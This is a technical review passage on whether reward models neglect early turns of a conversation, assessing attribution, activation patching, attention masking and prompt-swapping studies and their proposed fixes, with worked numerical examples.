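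The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages a turn's effect over every order in which the turns could be added. If turn 1 comes first, it raises the gap from 0.2 to 1.0, and if it comes second, from 1.1 to 1.2. For the two turns, the calculation is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.0 - 0.2) + (1.2 - 1.1)\big] = 0.45$$

$$\phi_5 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1.1 - 0.2) + (1.2 - 1.0)\big] = 0.55$$

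The two values add up to 1.0, the full effect of mentioning the allergy. They don't mean that the gap would fall by 0.45 if we deleted turn 1.

The number of versions of the history needed for a full calculation doubles with each added turn. The seven turns before the hiker's last message require 128 versions, each scored with two replies. With 20 earlier turns, the number is more than a million, so researchers have to sample. Many of the versions are also missing several turns, which makes the problem of unnatural inputs worse.

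*SCAR* (2025) uses Shapley values to give a language model more detailed feedback. It divides the generated text into units, calculates each unit's value under the reward model, and adds that value to the reward at the unit's last token. The same calculation could instead divide a reward gap among the turns of a conversation history.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) describes it as a test of causal importance, in contrast to probes, which test what information is present. *Beyond Scores* (2026), a study of LLM judges that rate summaries, measures the effect of a patch as

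$$\text{effect} = \frac{X_{\text{patched}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}{X_{\text{clean}} - X_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

where *X* is the output of interest, "clean" is the original run and "corrupt" is the run with a changed input. An effect of 1 means that the patch fully restores the original output, and 0 means that it does nothing.

For a reward model, *X* can be the reward gap. A third invented model has a gap of 2.0 under the peanut allergy and −1.0 under the sunflower-seed allergy. We run the sunflower version but copy in the vectors for the allergy words from the peanut version. At an early layer, this raises the gap to 1.7, an effect of 0.9. At a late layer, it raises the gap only to −0.9, an effect of 0.03, while copying the vectors for the user's latest message at that layer raises it to 0.8, an effect of 0.6. By the late layer, much of the allergy information has moved from turn 1 to turn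 8.

In patching, the two runs differ only in turn 1, so anything that a patch restores must have started there. An attention map might wrongly make turn 8 look like the source. Patching also takes less compute because of the causal mask, which lets both replies share the same history vectors.

Patching requires the two versions to line up token by token, but "peanut" and "sunflower seed" may not have the same number of tokens. A patch can also create combinations of vectors that never occur in normal use. If the edit barely changes the gap, as in the model that went from 1.2 to 1.0, the denominator is only 0.2, so an error of 0.05 in a score changes the measured effect by 0.25.

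*Beyond Scores* uses two versions of the method. One patches a six-token window starting at the changed word, to find where the judge processes the change. The other patches only the last token at each layer, to find which layers form the rating. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also locates a compact evaluator in the middle to late layers of LLM judges. Layers and circuits do not correspond to turns in the conversation.

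### Patching and feature studies of reward models

Several studies have looked inside scalar reward models, but none of those described here tests whether early turns count for less than late ones, and most could not have tested this with the designs they used.

*reward-lens* offers the most direct patching evidence. It examines Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, two reward models based on Llama 3 8B. Each model has 64 components, an attention part and a feed-forward part in each of its 32 layers. It ranks the components by how much their output at the final token adds to the score, and again by how much patching them changes the score. The two rankings didn't agree, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

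On one pair of replies, Skywork-Reward's last feed-forward component added the most to the score, but patching its first feed-forward component had the largest effect. *reward-lens* suggests that other paths can make up for a late component, while nothing can replace the early processing. The correlations between contribution and patching effect come from only one pair for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety), so their exact values aren't reliable, but they are still a reason not to treat a component's contribution as its influence.

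The patches in *reward-lens* copy vectors between a run with the better reply and a run with the worse one. Both runs have the same history, so copying the history's vectors changes nothing, and any effect must come from the replies. To test early turns, researchers would have to patch between runs with different histories, as in the peanut example.

Other studies use sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features have recognisable meanings, such as ethical considerations. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of such features at the final token. This makes it possible to see which features raised the score, but a feature for allergies at the final token doesn't show which turn mentioned an allergy.

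Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, looked for features related to safety. They added up each feature's activity at the ends of sentences, in the prompt as well as the reply, and ranked features by

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C}$$

where *h*<sup>+</sup> and *h*<sup>−</sup> are the totals with the chosen and the rejected reply, and *C* is a constant. Activity in the shared history cancels in the top of the fraction but still increases the bottom. If *C* is 5, a feature with an activity of 1 in the chosen reply and none elsewhere scores 0.17. If the same feature also has an activity of 5 in the history, it scores only 0.06. The method suits a search for differences between replies, but it tends to overlook features that are active throughout a conversation.

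*Preference Instability in Reward Models* averages features over the tokens of the reply, so it also leaves out the features at the tokens of earlier turns. Its autoencoder helped detect inputs that had reversed the model's preference. *SteerRM* (2026) reduces bias towards surface formatting by suppressing the features linked to it. Both studies show that researchers can find and correct some biases without retraining a reward model, but neither examines bias between turns.

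The 2024 LessWrong post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* found a feature that depends on earlier text. It activated on "No problem!" only after a "Thank you", and adding both phrases to a correct answer raised the reward. Removing this feature and three related ones lowered the reward again, but not always to its original level. The reward model, based on the older GPT-J, could therefore link two phrases across a short distance. All the prompts written for these tests had fewer than 100 tokens, and none had multiple rounds of conversation.

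## Attention maps and masking in trained reward models

Two studies tested whether scalar reward models trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, neglect the conversation history. Both mapped the model's attention, deleted text from the start of its input, and attributed their findings to attention. Each then added a term to the training loss to change where the model attends.

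### Removing the history from the front

Dou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model with one pass through the HH-RLHF training pairs. On the validation pairs, they removed more and more of the history, starting at its first token, and gave the model the rest along with the reply. Accuracy fell slowly at first:

| History removed | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
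| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

They conclude that the model learned a shortcut and relies mostly on the reply, but the last row shows that it also uses the history, mainly the end of it. Removing the first 90% of the history lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and removing another 7% lowered it by 6.6 more. With 97% removed, accuracy was still 11.8 points above chance, down from 22, and most of those 11.8 points probably come from the reply alone.

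The last tenth of a history often contains the latest user message. In one conversation from Dou and colleagues, that message makes up 11 of the history's 99 words. Keeping the last tenth of the words removes only "Thanks!" from the message and leaves "Are there any tips when switching to a plant-based diet?", while keeping the last 3% leaves only "a plant-based diet". The steep part of the curve may simply be where truncation removes the user's question.

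Short conversations also make the result harder to interpret. When a pair has no earlier exchange, removing 90% of the history removes most of the only question. If such pairs make up a quarter of the data, as in the rough estimate for HH-RLHF above, they could account for the whole 3.5-point drop, with accuracy falling by 14 points on them and not at all on longer conversations. Cutting by turns instead of tokens would have separated the two groups.

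The flat first half of the curve is more relevant to the peanut case. The hiker mentions the allergy at the start, so the first small cut would remove it. If 2% of pairs depended on something in the first half of the history, a model that used it perfectly would lose about one point without that half, because it would have to guess on those pairs. The observed loss was 0.1 points. Either the model makes little use of early remarks or hardly any pairs depend on them, and the curve is consistent with both.

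Noisy labels make it even harder to tell whether the test set or the reward model is at fault. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) points out that preference datasets contain incorrect and ambiguous labels, and that most pairs reflect only a weak preference. Since even Anthropic's researchers often disagreed with their crowdworkers, a model that predicts 72% of the labels may not have much room to improve. It would help to test people or a strong LLM judge on the shortened conversations. The test set would be at fault if they also predicted the labels almost as well without the first 90% of the conversation, and the reward model would be at fault if they did much worse.

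### Where the relevant text is

Dou and colleagues also examined where relevant text appears in HH-RLHF conversations. They divided each history of more than 300 tokens into ten equal segments. For each segment, they showed GPT-4o the full history, both replies and the segment, and asked whether the segment was key to the quality of the replies. They checked GPT-4o's answers against a small set of labelled examples. Relevant segments appeared throughout the histories but were most common near the end, in both the training and the validation data.

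They consider this pattern normal for conversation and suggest that it taught the reward model to neglect earlier text. This explanation is based on the training data and would apply to any architecture.

GPT-4o's labels probably overstate how often early text determines which response is better. In the hiking conversation, a turn about packing light is relevant to the choice of snack, but it doesn't help choose between apple slices with sunflower-seed butter and apple slices with peanut butter. Also, when two segments contain the same information, both count as relevant even though the model needs only one. The labels are still some evidence that early text sometimes matters in HH-RLHF, which gives some support to the view that the model underuses it.

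### Attention to the history and the reply

The attention maps support only part of what Dou and colleagues conclude from them. They divided the history into five equal segments and measured how the model distributed its attention when it scored a reply. Start and end markers received between 60% and 89% of the attention, depending on the layer, as expected of attention sinks. The five history segments together received 5% to 22%, and the reply received 6% to 20%.

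The history therefore gets a small share of the attention, about 15% on average across the map's seven groups of layers, but the reply gets only about 10%. The history's total is equal to or higher than the reply's in six of the groups and one percentage point lower in the seventh. These figures don't show the model attending to the reply at the expense of the history, although each history token may still get less attention than each reply token because the history is often longer.

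The attention on markers is also hard to interpret. The start marker comes before everything else, so its vector can't contain anything about the conversation, but an end marker after the history can contain information from every turn. The model's input has one end marker after the history and another after the reply, but the map has only one end-marker column, between the history and the reply. If that column refers to the first end marker, attention to it could carry information about the allergy to the final token. On average, the start marker received 41% of the attention and the end marker 34%. The share that could deliver information about the history would then be up to 49%, not counting attention to reply tokens that have already gathered information from earlier turns.

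The last fifth of the history received about a third of the attention, compared with 20% under an even spread. The extra attention may be justified, since relevant text is also more common near the end.

A second set of maps compares pairs that the model judged correctly with pairs that it got wrong. The pairs come from RMB, a reward model benchmark that covers helpfulness and harmlessness. Dou and colleagues report that the model gave the history more attention when it was right. But the values in each row of both maps add up to about 1 across the ten history segments, so the maps appear to show how attention is distributed within the history, not how much the history received in total.

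In correctly judged pairs, the first two tenths of the history drew an average of 26% of this attention and the last tenth drew 16%. In misjudged pairs, the figures were 17% and 20%. Recency bias would look like this, with the model attending more to late text when it makes mistakes. However, the difference almost vanishes in the last eight layers, and the two groups contain different conversations. The pairs that the model judged correctly may have been easier, or their relevant text may have come earlier. To rule this out, researchers would have to move the same remark to different positions within the same conversation.

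### Edited conversations

Dou and colleagues edited two conversations by hand and scored the same reply before and after each edit. In one, about a plant-based diet, a reply recommending meal prepping scored 3.06. They then changed the user's reasons for the diet and changed the last message to a request for tips on reducing environmental impact. Meal prepping doesn't answer that request well, but the reply still scored 2.91.

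The edit changed the latest message too, so this result isn't an example of recency bias, even though it looks bad. If the model failed here, it failed to account for late text as well as early text. The example also compares raw scores across two different histories, and training on pairs that share a history leaves the difference between such scores largely unconstrained. It would have helped to score a better reply to the new question. If that reply scored 5, then 2.91 for the meal prepping reply would be fine.

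The second conversation is closer to the peanut case. Early on, a user says that a new laptop is for work and browsing, and doesn't need to be powerful. In the last message, the user asks for laptops suitable for everyday office work. A reply listing gaming laptops scored 1.52. When Dou and colleagues changed the last message to ask for "a few more laptops" without mentioning office work, the score rose to 2.36, even though the earlier remark still made gaming laptops a poor choice. We would expect this from a model that scores replies mainly against the latest message, but it is a single example and again compares raw scores.

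A larger test used RPR, a dataset that gives each question two scenarios that reverse which of two replies is better. The reward model switched correctly in 19% of cases and kept the same favourite in the other 81%. A fixed favourite is right in one of the two scenarios, so the model's accuracy was about 60%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't adapt enough to the history. The test reveals little about position, because it changes a question's scenario rather than where a remark appears in a long conversation.

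### Training the model to attend to the history

The proposed repair, AttnRM, adds two terms to the usual loss. Before training, an LLM goes through the training conversations with more than 300 tokens of history and marks the relevant segments, using the procedure described above. Dou and colleagues call this LLM the verifier. For each token *i* in a relevant segment, the method calculates how well its key matches the final token's query in each layer *l*, and then averages over the tokens and layers:

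$$Z = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\mathbf{q}^{(l)}_{\text{last}} \cdot \mathbf{k}^{(l)}_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

Here *R* is the set of tokens in the relevant segments and *L* is the number of layers. *Z* is the attention strength. A second quantity, *J*, measures how unevenly the attention falls on those tokens, much like a standard deviation. If A is the better reply and B the worse one, the full loss is

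$$-\log \sigma(\text{gap}) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(Z_A + Z_B) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,(J_A + J_B)$$

with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2. The disparity term is there because the model otherwise tended to raise *Z* by putting a lot of attention on a few tokens, which might be useful only in the training set.

The attention bonus is the same for both replies. In the peanut case, the model would receive it for attending to the allergy after each reply, whether or not the allergy changed the reward gap. The ordinary preference loss still has to train the model to use that information. The bonus also applies only to the final token's attention, so the model gets no bonus for linking "peanut" to the allergy while it processes the reply.

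The paper describes the quantity as softmax attention, but the formula uses match scores from before the softmax, so a model could get the bonus without moving any attention. Suppose the final token has a match score of 2 with both "allergy" and "boots", so that each gets half of the attention. If training adds 3 to both scores, the split stays equal, but the strength for "allergy" rises from 2 to 5.

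In practice, attention did move. Dou and colleagues mapped both models on a sample of conversations from RMB. Averaged over all layers, the shares were:

| Part of the input | Standard model | AttnRM |
|---|---:|---:|
| Start marker | 42% | 29% |
| End marker | 33% | 23% |
| First four fifths of the history | 10% | 23% |
| Last fifth of the history | 4% | 11% |
| Reply | 12% | 15% |

The history's share of attention more than doubled in AttnRM. The extra attention came from the markers, and the reply's share also rose slightly. AttnRM increased the tilt towards the end of the history, where the last fifth received about 32% of the history's attention, compared with about 26% in the standard model. This makes sense if the verifier mostly marked late segments as relevant, because AttnRM encourages attention to relevant text wherever it is, and in HH-RLHF that text is often late.

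### What AttnRM improved

The reward model scored slightly better on data that it hadn't trained on. Dou and colleagues tested it on WebGPT's comparisons of answers to questions, on SHP's Reddit comments, and on the two parts of RMB. Average accuracy over the four sets was:

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Standard | 58.80% |
| Label smoothing with adaptive margins | 59.77% |
| Weight averaging | 60.05% |
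| AttnRM | 60.74% |
| AttnRM with weight averaging | 60.90% |

Weight averaging, which trains several reward models and averages their weights, does not target attention. It still produced a gain on its own that was nearly two thirds as large as AttnRM's, and adding AttnRM to it gained another 0.85 points. An improvement of about two points over a model that is right 59% of the time is welcome, but none of these test sets isolates pairs in which an early turn decides which reply is better.

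Dou and colleagues also used the reward models in reinforcement learning and had GPT-4o compare the resulting language models on 100 prompts per task. On helpfulness, the model trained with AttnRM won 38 comparisons against the one trained with the standard reward model, tied 40 and lost 22. On harmlessness, it won 36 and lost 20. It did best on summaries of Reddit posts, with 62 wins and 29 losses, which they attribute to the source text mattering more in summarisation. However, reading one long post is a different skill from tracking a remark through several turns, and the advantage over weight averaging on the same task was only 47 wins to 42.

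The ablations, in which Dou and colleagues removed one part of AttnRM at a time, could show whether relevance matters. The win rates below leave out ties and compare each version with the standard reward model:

| Version | Prompts from HH-RLHF | Prompts from other datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| No strength term | 54.7% | 54.1% |
| No disparity term | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| No verifier, all history tokens count | 57.5% | 62.8% |
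| Llama 3.1 8B as verifier | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o as verifier | 63.8% | 65.1% |

Removing the strength term hurt results the most, as expected under the attention account. The evidence for choosing relevant segments is weaker. On prompts from other datasets, Llama's choice of segments was no better than counting the whole history. On HH-RLHF prompts, choosing segments seemed to help, but the win rates of 63.8% (74 wins, 42 losses) and 57.5% (42 wins, 31 losses) come from so few decisive comparisons that the six-point difference could easily be chance. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the best version used the same model as verifier and judge.

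Win rates peaked at a bonus strength of 0.5, the chosen setting, and fell to between 55% and 58% at the weakest and strongest settings tested, 0.01 and 2. Dou and colleagues explain that too strong a bonus makes the model neglect the quality of the reply.

### Masking the history and reply together

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, ran a similar test on a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, also trained on HH-RLHF. Zang joined the history and the reply, divided the result into ten equal stages and masked them from front to back. Accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply once the mask passed 80%.

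This result is less informative than the previous masking test because the mask eventually covers the reply. Suppose the history has 300 tokens and the reply has 60. Masking the first 80% of the 360 tokens leaves the last 12 tokens of the history and the whole reply. Masking the first 90% removes the whole history and the first 24 tokens of the reply. Even a perfect reward model would do worse with part of the reply masked.

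Another problem arises when the two replies differ in length. If the other reply in the pair has 140 tokens, the same 80% mask removes all 300 tokens of its history and 52 tokens of the reply. The model then scores one reply with some history and the other with none, so the part of each score that depends only on the history no longer cancels, and the reward gap can change for reasons unrelated to quality.

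Zang also tracked how attention accumulates from the first stage to the last. Accumulated attention grew steadily in sequences the model judged correctly but jumped in the late stages of those it misjudged. Zang interprets the jump as a loss of information from the prompt. But the late stages contain most or all of the reply, so the jump could mean heavier attention to the reply, to the latest message or to an end marker. The correct and incorrect cases are also different conversations, as in the maps by Dou and colleagues.

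A causal mask blocks only later tokens, so the final token can attend to every turn. Zang gets this backwards in explaining these results, writing that causal masking prevents a model from interacting with preceding tokens. A bidirectional model could also update its vector for "allergy" after processing "peanut" in reply B, but a causal model can still compare the two words when it processes the reply, so the mask alone doesn't explain a bias toward late text.

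### Copying attention from a bidirectional model

Zang's remedy, interaction distillation, trains the reward model to imitate the attention of DeBERTa-large, a much smaller model in which every token can attend to every other. Zang fine-tuned this teacher on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to classify whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

For each preference pair, the teacher receives the conversation with the better reply and the conversation with the worse one, joined into a single text. Its attention therefore covers links within each conversation and links between the two. A scalar reward model never calculates the second kind because it scores each reply separately. During training, Zang takes the reward model's queries and keys and calculates what its attention would be if it could look in both directions and across both conversations. The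 extra loss penalises the distance between this simulated attention and the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \frac{1}{4}\left[\frac{\lVert T_{AA} - S_{AA}\rVert + \lVert T_{AB} - S_{AB}\rVert}{n_A} + \frac{\lVert T_{BB} - S_{BB}\rVert + \lVert T_{BA} - S_{BA}\rVert}{n_B}\right]$$

*T* stands for the teacher's attention maps and *S* for the simulated ones. *T*<sub>AB</sub> is the attention from the conversation with reply A to the conversation with reply B, and *n<sub>A</sub>* and *n<sub>B</sub>* are their lengths. Zang multiplies this loss by a constant and adds it to the preference loss. Training takes about 5% longer per batch. Scoring needs no extra computation, since the finished reward model runs without the teacher and with its normal causal mask.

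By default, Zang applies this loss only to the last layer, where the score depends on just the final token's attention. In a 400-token conversation, the final token accounts for 400 of the map's 160,000 attention values. The loss applies to all 160,000, and to the maps between conversations too, so it mostly trains attention that the finished model either never calculates or doesn't use for the score. Distillation can still change the score, because all positions share the same query and key weights and because the loss also adjusts earlier layers. But it doesn't directly correct how the final token uses the history.

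The teacher was also not trained for this task. It was trained on SNLI to compare short sentences, which could help it detect a contradiction between "peanut allergy" and "peanut butter", but it was never trained to identify which remark from turn 1 should decide between two replies in turn 8.

### What distillation improved

Zang used GPT-4o to compare language models trained with different reward models, with 100 samples in each of five rounds, and averaged the results:

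| Opponent | Task | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard reward model | Helpfulness | 37 | 39 | 24 | 60.7% |
| Standard reward model | Harmlessness | 42 | 36 | 22 | 65.6% |
| Standard reward model | Summaries | 49 | 21 | 30 | 62.0% |
| Weight averaging | Helpfulness | 29 | 50 | 21 | 58.0% |
| Weight averaging | Harmlessness | 47 | 21 | 32 | 59.5% |
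| Weight averaging | Summaries | 48 | 12 | 40 | 54.5% |

Leaving out ties makes the advantage look larger. If each tie counted as half a win, the first win rate would be 56.5%. Zang reports that the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Average accuracy on RMB and RewardBench rose from 64.8% to 68.1%, compared with 66.8% for weight averaging. (Zang's text gives 68.25% instead of 68.08%, apparently because of a typo in one of the six scores.) The largest gain was in RewardBench's reasoning section, from 61.4% to 67.2%. RewardBench is mostly single-turn, so better use of a long conversation is unlikely to explain that gain.

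Zang's ablations suggest that attention within a conversation matters more than attention between the two replies. Removing the distillation of attention within a conversation lowered the win rate over the standard model by 8.3 points, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness. Removing the distillation of attention between replies lowered it by 2.4. Skipping the SNLI training lowered it by 5.4, while replacing DeBERTa with BERT, an older bidirectional model, made almost no difference. Some of what the teacher passes on seems to depend on its having learned to compare sentences.

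Zang tried distilling 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers and got the best results with one. If causal attention damaged the reward model throughout, we might expect correcting more layers to help more. Zang's explanation is that the two models have different numbers of layers, so layers other than the last don't correspond.

### Other explanations for the gains

Zang concludes that flaws in attention limit reward models more fundamentally than noisy data does, but the paper's results don't establish this. On RMB, distillation raised accuracy by one to two points over the standard model. Adding weight averaging to distillation raised it by a further 2.4 points, although weight averaging by itself added only half a point. The two methods seem to complement each other, which is no reason to call either problem more fundamental.

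The gains also don't confirm the attention account more generally. AttnRM receives an LLM's assessment of which text matters, which the standard model doesn't have, and Zang's reward model learns from a teacher trained on another dataset. Either could improve a reward model without making it better at using early turns, for example by stopping it from fitting accidental features of the training replies.

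A stricter control would train the model to attend to the same number of irrelevant tokens at similar positions in the history. If that worked as well as AttnRM, the benefit would come from the extra constraint rather than the relevance of the text. The equivalent for Zang's method would be to shuffle the teacher's attention map before the reward model copies it.

An even simpler test would be to repeat the original masking diagnosis on the repaired model, but neither study reports the masking curve after its repair. If AttnRM has learned to use early turns, removing the first half of the history should now lower its accuracy by more than 0.1 points, at least on pairs that depend on that half. In the two edited conversations, AttnRM's score for the meal-prepping reply fell from 2.89 to 1.57 after the edit, and its score for the gaming laptops barely changed (1.37 before and 1.41 after). Both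 changes are more sensible than the standard model's, which hints that AttnRM does use early turns, but Dou and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem.

Later work involving some of the same researchers puts more emphasis on the data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DARM*, argue that reward models learn to ignore the history from training examples in which the quality of a reply hardly depends on it. They leave attention alone and add a term that increases

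$$I(h;\, r \mid y)$$

the mutual information between the history *h* and the predicted reward *r*, given the reply *y*. This is zero when the reply alone fixes the score, and it grows as the score of the same reply varies more predictably with the history. They report more accurate scoring than strong baselines, both on data like the training set and on other data.

This targets the score itself, which is closer to the problem than an attention map. But mutual information can rise without any improvement in judgment. For example, a model could add 2 to every score when a conversation mentions an allergy. Its scores would then depend on the history, but the reward gap between the safe snack and the dangerous one would stay the same. The preference loss can't prevent such a shift, because it depends only on the gap. A model could also satisfy the new term by responding only to the latest message,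 and the preference loss does little to prevent that in data where the latest message usually determines which response is preferred.

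## Removing, swapping and changing the prompt

The prompt is everything a reward model reads before the reply, which in a dialogue is the conversation history. Researchers have deleted whole prompts, swapped them for unrelated ones and changed single details in them. These tests can show whether a score depends on the prompt at all, but most use single-message prompts and so can't separate the effect of an early turn from that of the latest one.

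### Swapping in unrelated prompts

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a public scalar reward model, on two of its training datasets. For each preference pair, they measured the reward gap between the two replies with the original prompt, then with other prompts drawn at random from the dataset. The new gaps varied from prompt to prompt but stayed centred near the original values.

In the peanut case, we could replace the whole hiking conversation with a request for help with a tax form. Neither snack answers that request, and the allergy no longer gives reply A an advantage. If the original score gap came from the allergy, it should shrink to about 0. If the gap doesn't change, it came from the replies themselves.

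A stable gap isn't always a mistake. A clear, accurate reply is better than one full of invented facts under almost any prompt. QRM-Llama3-8B had also trained on these pairs, so it may have memorised some of the winners. The result is good evidence that the replies account for most of the gap, but we can't tell from it how often this leads the model to pick the wrong reply.

A reward model can react to a very small change in the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B on the same reply under two prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The model's scores were systematically higher under the white or male version of the prompt. Ideally, the score would stay the same, so more sensitivity to the prompt isn't always better.

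The paper separates the reward model's constant bonus for one version of the prompt from its preference for content tailored to the prompt it was scoring. Only the preference for tailored content changes what GRPO teaches, because this reinforcement learning algorithm compares replies only within the same prompt, where every reply gets the same constant bonus. In the three-part split of a score, the constant bonus belongs to *a*(*h*) and the preference for tailored content to *c*(*h*, *y*). Mao and colleagues measured score gaps, in which *a*(*h*) cancels, so the constant bonus would not affect whether a reward model passes their test.

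### Searching for the prompt-free gap

To put a number on how much of a gap comes from the replies, Mao and colleagues calculate the prompt-free gap, the offset *d* that brings the average preference to 50%:

$$\mathbb{E}_h\big[\sigma\big(g(h) - d\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here *g*(*h*) is the reward gap under prompt *h*, and *g*(*h*) − *d* is the prompt-related gap.

They derive this condition from information theory. They first require that the prompt-related preference share no information with the prompt-free one. A useless answer, in which the prompt-related gap is infinite everywhere and the prompt-free gap cancels it out, would meet that requirement. They therefore also require the prompt-related preference to be as uncertain as possible across the dataset, and a yes-or-no preference is most uncertain when it averages 50%.

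The average preference falls steadily as *d* rises, so a binary search can find the answer without training another model. Suppose that the gap between replies A and B is 4 under one prompt and 1 under each of two others, and that all three prompts have equal weight. If scores always lie between −5 and 5, the gap must lie between −10 and 10. The search tries the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the answer:

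| Offset tried | Average preference for A | Interval that remains |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 81% | 0 to 10 |
| 5 | 10% | 0 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 39% | 0 to 2.5 |
| 1.25 | 61% | 1.25 to 2.5 |
| 1.875 | 49% | 1.25 to 1.875 |

The prompt-free part of the gap settles at about 1.84, a little below the mean gap of 2. This leaves prompt-related gaps of 2.16, −0.84 and −0.84, which correspond to preferences for A of 90%, 30% and 30%. Under the second and third prompts, the model still scores A higher by 1, but that is less than usual, so the prompt-related part favours B.

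The prompt-free gap is close to the mean gap here, but the two can differ hugely. In an extreme example from Mao and colleagues, one reply scores a million under one prompt in a thousand and 0 under the rest. The other scores 0 under that rare prompt and 1 under the rest. The mean gap is about 999 in favour of the first reply. The prompt-free gap is about −1, in favour of the second, which is better 99.9% of the time.

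The offset also depends on each prompt's weight. In principle, a prompt should get more weight if it is more likely to have led to these two replies. That probability is hard to calculate for most datasets, so Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the random ones. If the gap of 4 comes from the original prompt, raising its weight from a third to a half moves the offset from 1.84 to 2.5. At a weight of 1, the offset is 4 and the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Two studies that use different weights could therefore report different prompt-free gaps for the same reward model and replies.

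### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

The training method uses this split to choose pairs. At each step, it samples pairs and computes each pair's prompt-free gap, which is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's. A clustering algorithm divides the gaps into a low group and a high group, and the threshold is a moving average of the boundary between them. The reward model trains on pairs below the threshold, while pairs above it return to the pool, where they can be sampled again a limited number of times.

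This prioritizes pairs in which the reply people chose looks worse when judged without the prompt. Training on them either corrects that judgment or teaches the model to use the prompt.

Mao and colleagues trained reward models on 300,000 public preference pairs and compared them with standard training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds constructed pairs to weaken the influence of surface features. Average accuracy on RewardBench was:

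| Base model | Standard | RRM | Low prompt-free gaps first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 72% | 77% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66% | 70% | 75% |

These large gains also appeared when reward models trained on the Reddit data chose replies. With 32 candidates per prompt, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of single replies, rose from 35.8% to 44.7%.

The only result that involves a second turn comes from MT-Bench, which pairs a question with a follow-up. A language model trained with the standard reward model scored 7.83 on the first turn and 6.51 on the second. With the new method the scores were 8.44 and 8.03, so the drop between turns shrank from 1.32 points to 0.41. But MT-Bench grades the language model's own replies, so it doesn't test whether the reward model would penalize a second reply that ignores the first turn. The reward model had picked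 the training replies for prompts from UltraFeedback, a mostly single-turn collection, so the improvement may reflect better replies in general.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a sum of two parts may not describe every reward model. They simulated one that multiplied a reply's length by its fit with the prompt. The split was no longer exact, but most pairs with a shorter chosen reply still got lower prompt-free gaps, so the method would have trained on them first. They don't recommend using the prompt-related part as a score.

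### Deleting and changing a maths question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, changed the inputs of four reward models for maths. These models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so they are trained differently from a chatbot's reward model, which learns from preferences. Some judge the solution as a whole. Others, called process reward models, score every step, and for these Xu and colleagues used the score at the last step.

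They deleted the question, replaced it with the question from another problem, or deleted half of the solution's steps. In each case the reward model then picked one solution out of 8 or 16. The percentage of correct picks, averaged over four maths tests, was:

| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B, best of 16 | Skywork 7B, best of 16 | Llama outcome model, best of 8 | Llama process model, best of 8 |
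|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps deleted | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps deleted | 64.6 | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Question from another problem | 65.4 | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| No reward model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

The smaller Skywork model raised accuracy by only 2.1 points with the question included, because the language model that wrote the solutions was already good at these problems. Deleting the question lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, about a fifth of that gain. The Llama reward models chose among solutions from a much weaker language model, so they could raise accuracy more. Without the question, the outcome model lost 3.0 points of its 10.4-point gain and the process model lost 1.9 of its 8.2. The first column therefore understates how much the question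 matters, though all four models kept most of their benefit without it.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. They measured only how far this moved the scores, using the smaller Skywork model. Deleting the question moved the scores least, swapping it moved them more, and changing its numbers moved them most overall, particularly on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

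They conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent instead of understanding the problem. A more generous reading is that the models score solutions roughly as a careful human marker would. Take the question "Maya has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" and the solution "12 − 5 = 7, so Maya has 7 apples left." Without the question, a marker can still infer the problem from the solution and check the subtraction. If the question is changed to give Maya 15 apples, the same solution is wrong, and its score should drop a lot.

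The published measure gives the size of the change in score but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether the scores fell when the numbers no longer matched. Still, a model that ignored the question would give the same score whatever the numbers were. A reward model can work without a prompt and still score an answer very differently when the prompt contradicts it.

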